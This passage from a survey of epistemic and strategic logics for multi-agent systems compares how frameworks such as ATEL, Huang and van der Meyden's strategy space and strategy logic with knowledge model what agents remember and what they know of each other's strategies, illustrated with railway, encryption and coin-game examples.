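In the earlier example, the agent must push the first of two identical doors and pull the second, which it cannot do without memory. In the new model, its last action was "walk" when it is at the first door and "push" when it is at the second. "Pull if you have just pushed, otherwise push" is therefore a uniform memoryless strategy, and ⟨⟨a⟩⟩F out changes from false to true. The new model thus changes what the agent can do, even if the modeller only wanted to correct what it knows.

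Changing knowledge alone requires two relations for each agent, the old one for uniform strategies and the finer one for knowledge. The logic of Berthon and colleagues could accommodate this because it assigns relations to strategies rather than to agents. For each relation o, they suggest a finer relation o_a that also takes a's last action into account. One can then model an agent that remembers its actions by allowing it only strategies based on these finer relations.

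But with separate relations for knowledge and strategies, the agent at the second door would, strangely, know which door it is at and still have to do what it would do at the first. This is the reverse of ATEL, where agents have more memory for acting than for knowing. If an agent remembers its last action, there is usually no reason to forbid it to act on this information.

Remembering an action can be useful even when it does not help the agent find out what state it is in. In a game by Chatterjee and Doyen, the opponent secretly picks one of two states, and a blind player must alternate between actions a and b to reach the target with probability 1. The player always considers the same two states possible. A deterministic strategy that depends only on this set would repeat the same action, and the opponent could then keep the player from ever reaching the target. A player that remembers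 its last action only needs to choose the other one next.

#### What a finite memory can store

Strategies in *Verification of Robust Multi-Agent Systems* are finite-state devices that can store actions without any change to the model. Each device has internal states, called *modes*, and three rules. The first rule gives the starting mode for the first observation. The second selects an action and the third determines the next mode, both based on the current mode and observation.

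If the rules are deterministic, the device can store its last action even though the action is not an input to the last rule, because the current mode and observation determine it. If the original device has n modes, n(|Ac| + 1) modes are enough to also record the last action, or that there has been none. A device can also store a particular action permanently. For example, with two modes, the agent in the two-room model can remember that it went left, however long it waits.

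If the device selects actions at random but updates its mode deterministically, it cannot record which action it took. If the updates may be random too, it can make the random choice while updating its mode, store the result and act on it in the next step.

*Verification of Robust Multi-Agent Systems* does not define knowledge. A natural definition would be that the agent knows whatever is true after all histories that lead to the same mode and observation. What the agent knows would then depend on the device, and therefore on the agent's strategy.

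### Two trains and a controller

Jamroga's railway example shows how much remembering one's decisions can add to knowledge and to ability. Each of the two trains is away (a), waiting (w) or in the tunnel (t), so there are nine states. In w1t2, for example, train 1 is waiting and train 2 is in the tunnel. In each step, a train that is away can stay away or arrive, and a train in the tunnel can stay there or leave. The controller gives a green light to train 1 (let1) or train 2 (let2), and a waiting train enters the tunnel as soon as it has a green light. If only one train is away, the controller must give the green light to the other. In t1t2 the trains have crashed, and the system stays in that state.

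As before, the controller observes only which trains are away. The table, which follows from Jamroga's list of transitions, gives the next state for each decision and each observation the controller may then have:

| State | Decision | Both away | Only 1 away | Only 2 away | Neither away |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a1a2 | either | a1a2 | a1w2 | w1a2 | w1w2 |
| a1w2 | let2 | – | a1t2 | – | w1t2 |
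| w1a2 | let1 | – | – | t1a2 | t1w2 |
| a1t2 | let2 | a1a2 | a1t2 | w1a2 | w1t2 |
| t1a2 | let1 | a1a2 | a1w2 | t1a2 | t1w2 |
| w1w2 | let1 | – | – | – | t1w2 |
| w1w2 | let2 | – | – | – | w1t2 |
| w1t2 | let1 | – | – | t1a2 | t1t2 |
| w1t2 | let2 | – | – | w1a2 | w1t2 |
| t1w2 | let1 | – | a1w2 | – | t1w2 |
| t1w2 | let2 | – | a1t2 | – | t1t2 |
| t1t2 | either | – | – | – | t1t2 |

If both trains are away at first, the results are as follows:

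| What the controller remembers | Does it always know who is in the tunnel? | Can it prevent a crash? |
|---|---|---|
| current observation | no | no |
| current observation and last decision | no | yes |
| state trace | no | yes |
| state trace and own decisions | yes | yes |

#### What the controller knows

Each cell of the transition table contains at most one state. So if the controller knows the current state and remembers its decision, it can work out the new state from its next observation. It recognises a1a2, so from then on it always knows the exact state. It even knows when the trains have crashed, although it cannot observe a crash. For example, if it chooses let1 in w1t2 and then sees that neither train is away, the state must be t1t2.

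If the controller remembers only its state trace, it cannot tell which of two waiting trains it let in, because a1a2 w1w2 t1w2 looks the same to it as a1a2 w1w2 w1t2. If neither train is away after the next step, it cannot even rule out a crash.

Jamroga claims that a controller that has recall and also remembers its last decision always knows who is in the tunnel. This is correct if both trains are away at the start, but not for every starting state. If neither train is away at the start, the controller cannot tell w1w2, w1t2, t1w2 and t1t2 apart and has no earlier decision to go by.

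#### What the controller can do

Jamroga concludes that a controller that remembers its decisions can prevent a crash because it knows who is in the tunnel. But from a1a2, it can do so by remembering only what it has observed. Whenever neither train is away, it can follow this rule:

- If only train 1 was away just before, give train 2 the green light. Otherwise, give it to train 1.
- Do not change the light until a train is away again.

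The transition table shows why the rule works. If only train 1 was away just before, the state is now w1t2, and let2 keeps train 1 waiting. If only train 2 was away, the state is t1w2, and let1 keeps train 2 waiting. If both were away, both are now waiting, and the controller lets train 1 in and then keeps train 2 waiting. The rule depends only on past observations, so it is a uniform strategy over state traces, and a device with two modes can carry it out.

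The rule shows that a controller remembering only states does not need Jamroga's condition that the trains never arrive at the same moment. The thesis also states that such a controller cannot prevent a crash in general, but this is true only for possible starting states where neither train is away. Even if no crash has happened yet, let1 may cause one in w1t2, and let2 may cause one in t1w2.

The controller's decisions affect its later ability. Suppose it has followed the rule and let train 1 in after both arrived together. In ATEL-R*, it can now prevent a crash only if a single strategy works after every trace that looks the same to it, including a1a2 w1w2 w1t2, which does not follow the rule. No strategy works after all of these traces, so in ATEL-R*, at the start the controller can prevent a crash, but it loses this ability by following the rule that prevents one. If it remembers its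 decisions, it keeps the ability.

Storing the last decision in the state lets a controller without recall prevent a crash from the start. Its memoryless strategy is to choose let1 when both trains are away and to repeat its last decision when neither is. Storing only the controller's decisions increases the number of states reachable from a1a2 from nine to 15.

Such a controller prevents crashes but still does not always know whether the tunnel is occupied. When neither train is away and its last decision was let1, the state may be w1w2, t1w2 or t1t2. If it also knows its strategy, it can rule out t1t2, a crash, but not w1w2, because the trains may have just arrived together.

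## Strategies as part of the system's state

In ATL and ATEL, a strategy only generates paths and does not affect what agents know. Huang and van der Meyden instead store every agent's strategy in the global state of an interpreted system, next to the agents' local states. Two points of the system can then be identical except for one agent's strategy, and formulas can refer to that difference.

### From an environment to a strategy space

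The construction starts from an *environment*. Like a concurrent game structure, it has states, actions, transitions and propositions, but it differs in four ways:

- some of the states are marked as initial;
- an observation function O_i, which gives agent i's observation in each state, replaces i's observation relation;
- a joint action may have several possible results;
- every action is available in every state.

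To model an unavailable action, one lets it have the same effect as some available one.

A strategy assigns a non-empty set of permitted actions to each state, so it is memoryless and may be nondeterministic. The modeller chooses a set Σ of joint strategies, each with one strategy per agent. Σ may contain all uniform joint strategies or only one of them.

The environment and Σ together generate an interpreted system, the *strategy space*. Each of its global states contains a state of the environment, a local state for each agent and a strategy for each agent. Let r_env(m), r_i(m) and r_σ(i)(m) be the environment's state, agent i's local state and agent i's strategy at moment m of run r. The strategy space contains exactly the runs that meet four conditions for all agents i and moments m:

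1. The run starts in an initial state of the environment, and the strategies at moment 0 form a joint strategy in Σ.
2. r_i(m) = O_i(r_env(m)). An agent's local state is its current observation.
3. Some joint action leads from r_env(m) to r_env(m + 1), and each agent's part in it is an action that the agent's strategy permits in r_env(m).
4. r_σ(i)(m + 1) = r_σ(i)(m). Agents keep their strategies for the whole run.

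In this example, the two-room model has the hallway as its only initial state. Since all actions have the same effect once the agent is in a room, only its choice in the hallway matters. Let L be the strategy "go left" and R the strategy "go right". If Σ contains only these two, the strategy space has two runs. In one, the agent follows L and stays in sL from moment 1 on, and in the other it follows R and stays in sR. If Σ also contains the strategy LR, which permits both actions, there are two more runs in which the agent follows LR, one to each room.

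### Strategies in knowledge operators

The name σ(i) refers to the component of the global state that holds i's strategy. Huang and van der Meyden allow this name in knowledge operators wherever an agent's name can appear. The operator D_G normally expresses the distributed knowledge of a group G. In the strategy space, D_G φ holds at a point if φ holds at every point that agrees with it on all the components in G. When G contains strategies, Huang and van der Meyden suggest reading D_G φ as "φ is deducible from the information in G", because a strategy observes nothing and performs no actions.

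| Operator | What i's conclusions rest on |
|---|---|
| K_i | its current observation |
| D_{i,σ(i)} | its current observation and its own strategy |
| D_{i,σ(i),σ(j)} | its current observation, its own strategy and j's strategy |

Suppose the agent in the two-room model has followed L and is now in the left-hand room. K_a inL is false, as in ATEL, but D_{a,σ(a)} inL is true. If the agent had followed LR and happened to go left, D_{a,σ(a)} inL would also be false.

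The third operator matters when b puts a coin into one of two boxes while a's back is turned. Neither a's observation nor a's own strategy reveals where the coin is. If b's strategy is "always use the left-hand box", then a knows, in the sense of D_{a,σ(a),σ(b)}, that the coin is in that box.

Huang and van der Meyden also use these operators to analyse a theft of credit card data. A payment processor is supposed to erase a customer's card number after each purchase. An attacker, A, can exploit a flaw to copy the processor's memory into variables that the attacker can read and write. The attacker's local state does not record where a number came from, so the attacker needs the knowledge expressed by D_{A,σ(A)} to distinguish a stolen number from one it wrote itself.

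An attacker may need to know another agent's strategy as well as its own. Suppose the processor erases the card number by overwriting it with a random one, but only after the merchant has acknowledged the payment. If the merchant takes too long, the processor tells the customer that the purchase is complete anyway. An attacker that copies a number at this stage cannot tell whether it is genuine or random. If the attacker knows that the merchant M is an accomplice whose strategy is never to acknowledge payments, it can conclude that the number is genuine. The operator for this case is D_{A,σ(A),σ(M)}.

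A knowledge operator can also have a strategy as its only index. The formula K_σ(j) φ means that φ follows from j's strategy, whatever the state and whatever the others do. Huang and van der Meyden use this to define Nash equilibria for two-player, one-round games. If player i's payoff is v, i's strategy is a best response to j's exactly when K_σ(j) "i's payoff is at most v" is true. The game has a Nash equilibrium if, at some point of the strategy space, each player's strategy is a best response to the other's.

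### Knowing which strategy someone is using

To express that i knows j's strategy, Huang and van der Meyden add variables for global states. The formula ∃x φ means that φ is true for some global state x that occurs in the system. A second construct, written here as same_i(x), is true if the current global state agrees with x on component i. Agent i knows which strategy j is using if

∃x (same_σ(j)(x) ∧ K_i same_σ(j)(x)).

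The first part requires x to contain j's current strategy, and the second requires j to have that strategy at every point i considers possible.

Suppose an observer b watches agent a enter the left-hand room. If L and R are the only possible strategies, b knows that a is following L. If LR is also possible, b knows what a did but not which strategy a is following, because both L and LR allow that move.

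Huang and van der Meyden explain that ATEL has no such formula because it evaluates formulas at states of the game, which do not include the agents' current strategies. While a is in the hallway, its state is s0 whether it is following L or R, so every ATEL formula has the same truth value in both cases. The operator ⟨⟨a⟩⟩ does not express which strategy a is using, since it concerns the strategies that a could use.

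In the strategy space, agents do not know even their own strategies in the sense of K_a. In the hallway, an agent following L has the same observation as one following R, so by K_a alone it does not know which way it is about to go. It knows this only in the sense of D_{a,σ(a)}.

### A secret bit on a public channel

Huang and van der Meyden's main example of what strategies reveal has four agents. A sender holds a secret bit s. An encrypter sees s and a key bit k, and writes one bit to a public channel c. A receiver sees k and c, and an eavesdropper sees only c. At the start, the channel is empty and all four combinations of s and k are possible.

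Only the encrypter has a choice. It can write s ⊕ k or s ⊕ k̄, where k̄ is the opposite of k, and ⊕ yields 1 if two bits differ and 0 if they are equal. Consider three of its strategies:

- *Mask*: always write s ⊕ k.
- *Leak*: write s ⊕ k if k is 0, and s ⊕ k̄ if k is 1. Either way, the encrypter combines s with 0, so the channel carries s itself.
- *Mix*: permit both actions at all times.

All three strategies are uniform because the encrypter sees the key. If Σ contains only Mask, the eavesdropper learns nothing about s. When c is 1, for instance, either s is 1 and the key is 0, or s is 0 and the key is 1. The receiver knows the key k, so it can compute s as c ⊕ k. If Σ contains only Leak, both the receiver and the eavesdropper can read s from the channel.

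Now let Σ contain all uniform strategies. The eavesdropper can never rule out either value of s, because the encrypter might be following Mask. With E for the eavesdropper and S for the sender, whose local state is s, this is the formula

G ¬∃x K_E ¬same_S(x).

But if the encrypter is following Leak, and the eavesdropper knows this, the eavesdropper learns s. Huang and van der Meyden point out that attackers can know this, for example if they planted a virus that now does the encrypting. A system can therefore pass a test based on K_E and still be insecure. The relevant operator for such an attacker is D_{E,σ(C)}, where C is the encrypter.

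The receiver depends on the strategy as well. If it sees k = 0 and c = 1, then s is 1 if the encrypter wrote s ⊕ k, but 0 if it wrote s ⊕ k̄. The table shows who can deduce s from the first step on when all uniform strategies are possible:

| Who reasons, and from what | Mask | Leak | Mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| eavesdropper, from c | no | no | no |
| eavesdropper, from c and the encrypter's strategy | no | yes | no |
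| receiver, from k and c | no | no | no |
| receiver, from k, c and the encrypter's strategy | yes | yes | no |

The encrypter has 16 deterministic uniform strategies, one for each way of assigning a channel bit to the four combinations of s and k. A receiver who knows the strategy can always recover s under four of them, where the channel carries s, its opposite, s ⊕ k or s ⊕ k̄. An eavesdropper who knows the strategy can also read s under the first two but learns nothing about it under the last two, so only the last two get the secret to the receiver and keep it from the eavesdropper.

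Security researchers have a stricter requirement, *nondeducibility on strategies*, which Wittbold and Johnson proposed in 1990. Every observation on the insecure side must be compatible with every strategy on the secure side. Huang and van der Meyden express this as

D_∅ ∀x ¬K_E ¬same_σ(C)(x),

where D_∅ means "at every point of the system". The encryption example does not meet this requirement. One of the encrypter's strategies always writes 0, so an eavesdropper who sees a 1 can rule that strategy out, although it still learns nothing about s.

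### Expressing ability through knowledge

The strategy space does not need a separate operator for ability. Huang and van der Meyden translate ⟨⟨A⟩⟩γ as

¬K_env ¬D_{env}∪σ(A) γ,

where σ(A) contains the strategies of all members of A. The formula works in two steps:

1. ¬K_env ¬ means "at some point with the same environment state". The agents' strategies may be different there, so this step selects strategies for A.
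2. D_{env}∪σ(A) keeps the environment state and A's new strategies fixed and lets everyone else's strategies vary. At all the resulting points, γ must be true.

In the hallway, the translation of ⟨⟨a⟩⟩X inL is true even if a is following R, because the first step can switch to L.

Huang and van der Meyden prove that the translation is correct under certain conditions, two of which affect how one builds the model. One concerns the agents outside A, who may do anything at any time in ATL but must follow memoryless strategies in the strategy space. Suppose a burglar must push the first of two identical doors and pull the second, while a guard does nothing. If only deterministic uniform strategies are allowed, the burglar cannot get through both doors, so under the translation the idle guard is able to keep the burglar in. Huang and van der Meyden avoid this by giving the agents outside A a strategy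 that permits every action in every state.

The other condition is that all states of the environment are initial. Otherwise, the current state might be unreachable under the strategy that the first step should select. For instance, no run from the hallway reaches sL under R.

The translation extends to ATEL, whose knowledge operators remain unchanged. A small change also turns objective into subjective ability. For a single agent, compare

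- ¬K_env ¬D_{env,σ(a)} γ: some strategy of a guarantees γ from the actual state;
- ¬K_env ¬D_{a,σ(a)} γ: some strategy of a guarantees γ from every state that looks the same to a.

For the blind agent at the light switch, with γ = X light, the first formula is true and the second is false if all strategies are uniform. In the same way, one can express that a group H has distributed knowledge of a successful strategy for A by using D_{H∪σ(A)} as the inner operator. Jamroga and van der Hoek needed a special operator for this.

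Common knowledge is harder. C_H φ requires φ to be true at every point one can reach by a chain of steps, each between two points that some member of H cannot tell apart. If one simply adds σ(A) to the group, the chain may also use steps that preserve only a strategy, and A's strategies may change in the other steps. Huang and van der Meyden use a variable to keep them fixed:

∃x C_H(same_σ(A)(x) → γ).

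This means that for some choice of strategies for A, it is common knowledge in H that γ comes about if A follows them.

### Keeping a strategy or choosing again

When one ability operator stands inside another, the semantics must settle whether agents keep the strategies they already have. Suppose a safe has two keys and opens for good if a and b turn them at the same moment. Consider

⟨⟨a⟩⟩G(closed ∧ ⟨⟨a,b⟩⟩F open).

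In ATL, this formula is true while the safe is closed. Agent a can keep it closed by never turning the key, and a and b always remain able to open it together. Strategies in ATL are *revocable*, so at the inner operator agent a can drop the strategy "never turn the key" and choose a new one. If strategies are *irrevocable*, the formula is false, because agent a must stick to the strategy that keeps the safe closed.

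In the strategy space, the two readings differ in a single operator:

- revocable: ¬K_env ¬D_{env,σ(a)} G(closed ∧ ¬K_env ¬D_{env,σ(a),σ(b)} F open)
- irrevocable: ¬K_env ¬D_{env,σ(a)} G(closed ∧ ¬D_{env,σ(a)} ¬D_{env,σ(a),σ(b)} F open)

The second K_env in the revocable formula allows all strategies to change. The irrevocable formula replaces it with D_{env,σ(a)}, which keeps a's strategy fixed and allows only b's to change.

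*ATL with strategy contexts*, by Brihaye and colleagues, handles the same choice differently. A *context* records which agents are committed to a strategy and what those strategies are. A new ability operator replaces the strategies of the agents it names and leaves the rest of the context unchanged, and another operator releases agents from their commitments. For example, consider the claim that agent a has a strategy such that, after its first step, agent b has a strategy for opening the safe. This is false in ATL, because b cannot open the safe alone, but true with strategy contexts, because a can adopt the strategy "always turn the key" and is still following it when b chooses.

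Such commitments also affect memory. The usual semantics discards the past at each new ability operator. *Decidability results for ATL\* with imperfect information and perfect recall* (2018) explains that the semantics can no longer do this when agents keep a strategy, because they continue to act on what they observed earlier.

An older proposal, made by van der Hoek, Jamroga and Wooldridge in 2005, introduced an operator for "if agent i committed to strategy c, then φ". To evaluate φ, one deletes from the model all transitions in which i departs from c. Huang and van der Meyden (2014), in *A Temporal Logic of Strategic Knowledge*, consider adding knowledge operators to this logic. Outside the commitment operator, K_j would describe an agent j who does not know that i is following c. Inside it, K_j would describe an agent who takes this into account, because every transition that conflicts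 with c has been deleted. The logic therefore could not express that i is following c without j knowing it. In the strategy space, a formula can use either K_j or D_{j,σ(i)} at any point.

### What the runs do not record

The strategy space records every agent's strategy but not the agents' actions. The third condition on runs requires only that some permitted joint action leads to the next state. If several do, the run does not determine which one the agents took.

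The box that may contain a silent alarm is such a case. If the box is empty and the agent's strategy permits both shaking and waiting, the two actions produce the same state trace and the same run, so no formula can distinguish them.

With a deterministic strategy, the run does determine the action, but the agent may still not know that it has performed that action. Suppose the agent follows the strategy "always shake", the box is empty, and it has just shaken the box without hearing anything. D_{a,σ(a)} empty is still false, because at the start of a run in which the box contains an alarm, the agent has the same strategy and also hears nothing. Since it has no memory and no clock, it cannot tell whether it has shaken the box yet. An agent can deduce its past actions from its strategy if it remembers what it has observed, but local states in the strategy space contain only the current observation.

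#### Recording an action and observing it

Huang and van der Meyden record actions only to reason about *knowledge-based programs*, which make actions depend on knowledge, as in "if you know that the lamp is off, press the switch". Such programs are circular, because what agents know also depends on how everyone acts. A program may therefore have several implementations or none. Huang and van der Meyden give a formula that is true exactly when the current joint strategy implements a given program. The formula has to mention actions, so they assume that the environment is *action-recording*, meaning that a proposition did_i(α) is true in a state exactly when agent i has just performed α. Storing the last joint action in the state makes any environment action-recording.

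As before, storing the action does not by itself let the agent know it. When a arrives in the left-hand room, did_a(left) is true but K_a did_a(left) is false, unless the observation function also reveals a's part in the stored action:

O′_a(q, α) = (O_a(q), α(a)).

With this function, K_a empty is true once the agent has shaken the empty box, whatever its strategy, and false again if it then waits for a step. But if its strategy is "shake at the start, then always wait", D_{a,σ(a)} empty remains true after the wait, because under this strategy an alarm would have gone off in the first step if the box were not empty. The agent needs both its last action and its strategy to conclude this. The change also gives agents additional uniform strategies, as does any model that lets them observe their last action.

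Observing one's actions has another advantage over relying on one's strategy when all states are initial, as the translation of ATL requires. Some runs then begin in the right-hand room although the agent's strategy is L. D_{a,σ(a)} inL is therefore false even after the agent has gone left, because it might have been in the right-hand room from the start. With the enlarged observation function, K_a inL is still true on arrival, provided that the model contains only pairs (q, α) in which α can lead to q, which excludes (sR, left).

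Huang and van der Meyden also mention a version with perfect recall, in which a local state would contain the sequence of the agent's observations and actions. They do not pursue it, because model checking would be undecidable. They note that it is unclear how to translate ATEL into this version. ATEL lets agents switch strategies in the middle of a game, but an agent that remembers going left could not switch to R without its past conflicting with the new strategy. Treating every state as initial may no longer solve this problem.

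### Strategies kept outside the model

Two other logics from 2014 combine knowledge with explicit strategies but store the strategies in an *assignment*, a list used alongside the state to evaluate a formula.

In *Reasoning about Knowledge and Strategies* (Belardinelli 2014), the assignment gives each agent one strategy, and the quantifier ∃x_i replaces agent i's strategy with another. K_i φ is true if φ is true, under the same assignment, in all states that look the same to i as the current one. Agents can therefore use everyone's strategies to predict the future, but they cannot use them to work out the past, because K_i also covers states that the current strategies would never have reached. In the two-room model, after going left under L, the agent does not know that it is in the left-hand room, but it knows what every agent would do next in either room.

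Belardinelli illustrates the logic with a guessing game. Player A secretly picks 0 or 1, then B picks 0 or 1, and A wins if the numbers match. Consider

∀x_A X ∃y_B K_B X win_B,

which means that whatever A's strategy is, B will have a strategy after A's move that B knows will win. According to the paper, this is false because B cannot tell which number A picked. Under the paper's definitions, however, the formula is true. Strategies there may depend on the whole global state, so "pick the number that A did not pick" is a single strategy that wins in both cases. Belardinelli acknowledges that the logic shares many of ATEL's shortcomings, and this is the same fault as with the blind agent at the light switch. In a strategy space with only uniform strategies, the corresponding formula ¬K_env ¬D_{B,σ(B)} X win_B is false after A's move, as it should be.

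*MCMAS-SLK* (Čermák, Lomuscio and colleagues, 2014) presents a program that checks formulas of *strategy logic with knowledge* (SLK). In SLK, ⟨⟨x⟩⟩ introduces a strategy x, and (a, x) binds agent a to it. Several agents can be bound to the same strategy. Strategies are memoryless and depend on local states, which avoids the problem in the guessing game.

SLK allows K_a only before formulas that do not depend on any earlier choice of strategy. K_a ⟨⟨x⟩⟩(a, x)… is allowed if the rest of the formula binds all the other agents too, but K_a X p is not, because what happens next depends on the strategies in use. When the algorithm reaches K_a, it discards the current bindings. SLK can therefore express that agents know a suitable strategy exists, but not what they know from the strategy they are following. Čermák and colleagues consider the restriction easy to lift. Lifting it would require deciding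 whether K_a keeps the bindings, as in Belardinelli's logic, or lets some of them vary.

Huang and van der Meyden add that SLK cannot represent an environment that behaves unpredictably. One would normally model the environment as an extra agent, but agents in SLK have deterministic memoryless strategies, so this agent would have to do the same thing each time the system returned to a state.

Sierra Miranda and Studer's 2025 logic stores more than any of these. Each state contains everyone's strategies, a history that includes the joint actions, and a record of which agents know whose strategies.

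| Logic | Where formulas are true or false | What an agent's knowledge rests on |
|---|---|---|
| ATEL | at a state | current observation |
| strategy space | at a point of a run with fixed strategies | current observation and any strategies named in the operator |
| Belardinelli's logic | at a state, with a strategy for each agent | current observation and, for predictions only, all strategies |
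| SLK | at a state, with bindings that K_a discards | current observation |
| Sierra Miranda and Studer's logic | at a history, with strategies and a record of who knows them | all observed states and actions, its own strategy and any others it has been told |

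## What agents know of one another's strategies

In the strategy space, each formula specifies whose strategies an agent may reason from. Most other logics make this choice once, in the truth condition for K_a, and often without mentioning it. Maubert and Murano (2018), in *Reasoning about Knowledge and Strategies under Hierarchical Information*, gave names to the two usual choices:

- Under the *uninformed semantics*, K_a φ is true after a history if φ is true after every history that looks the same to a.
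- Under the *informed semantics*, only those look-alike histories count in which everyone has followed the strategy they are actually using.

### What an observed action reveals

Suppose agent a draws a card that is either red or black and sees its colour, but agent b sees only the back. Then a raises the left or the right hand in full view of b, which does not change the card. The model has two states, "red" and "black", and b cannot tell them apart.

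Suppose the card is red and a raises the left hand, so the history is red, left, red. The history black, left, black looks the same to b, so b does not know the colour under the uninformed semantics. Nor would b have learned the colour if a had raised the right hand, because either colour is compatible with either hand.

Suppose b knows that a is following the strategy *Signal*, which prescribes the left hand for red and the right hand for black. The history black, left, black does not follow this strategy, so b can discard it and knows that the card is red. If a's strategy were "always left", b could know it and still learn nothing about the card. Similarly, in the encryption example of Huang and van der Meyden (2014), the eavesdropper could learn the secret bit from the channel only by knowing that the encrypter was following *Leak*.

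If b could observe only states, even knowing the strategy would not help b tell red from black. The histories (red, left, red) and (black, right, black) both follow Signal, and without the actions they look the same to b.

| Does b know the card is red? | b sees a's action | b sees only states |
|---|---|---|
| b knows that a follows Signal | yes | no |
| b does not know a's strategy | no | no |

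Assuming that agents see actions is therefore separate from assuming that they know strategies. *Knowledge Based Strategies* (2021), which studies games whose players cannot communicate, lists the two assumptions separately and allows each to hold or fail.

### Who uses which semantics

Maubert and Murano found the uninformed semantics in every epistemic extension of ATL and strategy logic they knew of, including ATEL and ATEL-R*. This semantics suits agents that cannot tell each other their plans, and distributed systems in which each component receives only its own program.

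The informed semantics comes from research on *distributed synthesis*, the task of computing a program for each component of a system so that the components together meet a specification. The specification has to hold in the system that results when the components run these programs. K_a therefore ranges only over histories that the programs can produce, as if every component knew all the programs. This is easy to overlook because the specifications contain only ordinary operators for time and knowledge. Maubert and Murano credit Bernd Puchala with noticing it in 2010.

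Whether a synthesis problem has a solution can depend on the choice of semantics. For example, the strategy Signal meets the specification "after a's signal, b knows the colour of the card" under the informed semantics, but no strategy meets it under the uninformed semantics, so there agents can never communicate by a prearranged code.

#### An agent's own strategy

Under the uninformed semantics, agents do not know even their own strategies, because K_a also covers histories in which agent a did something else. Maubert and Murano consider this appropriate for an agent that carries out its strategy step by step and cannot access what the strategy would have prescribed in other circumstances. A driver following spoken directions is an example.

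For agents that do know their own strategy, Maubert and Murano suggest letting them remember their own actions. Suppose agent a has followed a uniform strategy so far. Then any history that a cannot tell apart from the actual one, even by remembering its own actions, also follows the strategy, because at each step a took the same action in both histories and the strategy prescribes the same action in both. This is the converse of the earlier lemma about deterministic strategies. With perfect recall and a clock, knowing one's strategy and remembering one's actions therefore rule out exactly the same histories, as long as the agent never changes its strategy or its means of observation.

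This equivalence does not extend to other agents' strategies. In the card example, b sees everything a does, but a's strategy prescribes different actions in two states that b cannot tell apart. Here, seeing a's actions does not give b the same information as knowing a's strategy.

### Listing whose strategies each agent knows

Between the two extremes lie cases in which, for instance, two agents have shared their strategies in private. Belardinelli, Knight and colleagues (2021) cover these in *Reasoning About Agents That May Know Other Agents' Strategies*. Their models contain, for each agent a, a set A_a of the agents whose strategies a knows. To evaluate K_a φ, one considers all combinations of a history and an assignment of strategies such that

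- the history looks like the actual one to a;
- the agents in A_a have followed their strategies in it;
- the assignment gives the agents in A_a their actual strategies, while the strategies of all other agents may differ.

The third condition corrects an inconsistency in earlier versions of strategy logic with knowledge, including that of Maubert and Murano. In those versions, K_a ranges over all histories that agent a cannot distinguish from the actual one, which would be right if a knew nobody's strategy. But the future of each history is then evaluated under the actual strategies, which assumes that a knows all of them.

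Belardinelli, Knight and colleagues show the effect in a game of matching pennies. Player 1 secretly places a coin heads or tails up, then player 2 does the same, and each sees only their own coin. The table shows whether player 1 is sure to know if the coins match, whatever strategies the two players use:

| Strategies player 1 knows | Before the game: will they match? | Afterwards: do they match? |
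|---|---|---|
| only player 1's | no | no |
| only player 2's | no | yes |
| both | yes | yes |
| earlier semantics | yes | no |

In the last row, player 1 can predict the result before anyone moves but no longer knows it once both coins are on the table, even though player 1 forgets nothing. Observing states is enough in this game because each state records how the coins lie.

Knowing another agent's strategy can also increase what an agent can do. Suppose player 2's strategy is to play whatever player 1 played. This strategy is not uniform in the usual sense, because player 2 cannot see the first coin. But if player 2 knows player 1's strategy, player 2 can work out the coin's position from it. Belardinelli, Knight and colleagues therefore require a strategy to prescribe the same action after two indistinguishable histories only if both histories follow the strategies the agent knows. By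 this standard the copying strategy is uniform, and player 2 can guarantee a match. Since uniformity now depends on the other agents' strategies, one can test it only after every agent has a strategy.

The sets A_a are a fixed part of the model, so they are the same in every situation an agent considers possible. If b knows a's strategy, every agent knows that b knows it. Belardinelli, Knight and colleagues left the question of what agents know about who knows whose strategy to future work.

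### Information perspectives

Sierra Miranda and Studer replace the sets A_a with an *information perspective* I, a set of sequences of at least two agents in which no agent appears twice in a row. If ab is in I, then a knows b's strategy. If abc is in I, then a knows that b knows c's strategy, and so on for longer sequences.

Two further definitions describe I from the point of view of agent a:

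- I_a contains a itself and every agent b for which ab is in I. These are the agents whose strategies a knows.
- I[a] is the part of I that a knows about. It contains every sequence w of at least two agents for which aw is in I, and every sequence in I that begins with a.

For example, let I = {ba, aba}. This means that agent b knows a's strategy, and a knows that b knows it. Then I[a] is {ba, aba}, but I[b] is {ba}, because b does not know that a knows this.

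A state (χ, I, ρ) consists of an assignment χ of strategies to all agents, an information perspective I and a history ρ. In this state, agent a considers (χ′, I′, ρ′) possible if

1. χ′ gives every agent in I_a the same strategy as χ;
2. I′ contains everything in I[a];
3. ρ and ρ′ look alike to a, in both states and actions;
4. in ρ, the agents in I_a have followed their strategies under χ;
5. in ρ′, the agents in I′_a have followed their strategies under χ′.

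K_a φ is true if φ is true in every state that agent a considers possible. As usual, φ is common knowledge in a group if it is true in every state reachable by a chain of steps, each leading to a state that some member of the group considers possible.

Two small examples illustrate the definition. In the first, agent a can choose α or β in state v1. Choosing α leads to v2, where p is true, and choosing β leads to v3, where q is true. Agent a's strategy is to choose α. Agent b can distinguish all the states and both actions.

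- If I = {ba}, then K_b Xp is true at v1. In every state b considers possible, a's strategy prescribes α.
- If I is empty, K_b Xp is false, because b considers it possible that a's strategy prescribes β. But K_b(Xp ∨ Xq) is true, because the rules of the game are background knowledge for all agents.

It would make no difference here if the agents observed only states and not actions. At v1 nobody has acted yet, and one step later b can see whether the state is v2 or v3.

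### Introspection and truth

In this logic, an agent that knows something also knows that it knows it. Logicians call this *positive introspection* and write it as K_a φ → K_a K_a φ. This holds mainly because of condition 2. I[a] includes all of I's sequences that begin with a, so in every state a considers possible, a knows at least the strategies it actually knows. It already considers possible everything it would consider possible in such a state.

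#### When knowledge can be false

What an agent knows in this sense may be false. One source of error is the information perspective. Let I = {aba} in the example above. Agent a then "knows" that b knows a's strategy, but b does not know it because ba is missing from I, so K_a K_b Xp is true at v1 and K_b Xp is false. To exclude such cases, Sierra Miranda and Studer call an information perspective *truthful* if it contains w whenever it contains aw and w has at least two members.

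The other source of error is an agent that departs from its strategy. Suppose b knows that a's strategy prescribes α, but a chooses β. The actual history then violates condition 4, so b considers no state possible, and K_b φ is true for every φ, including contradictions. Sierra Miranda and Studer prove that if I is truthful and a does not know a contradiction, then everything a knows is true, so there is no other source of error. They compare this to logics of distributed systems in which only processes that have not failed are sure to have true knowledge.

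The second case is hard to accept as a description of what b knows, especially if b did not notice the slip. If b sees neither a's action nor its result, one would expect b to keep believing, falsely, that a chose α, but under condition 4 b knows everything.

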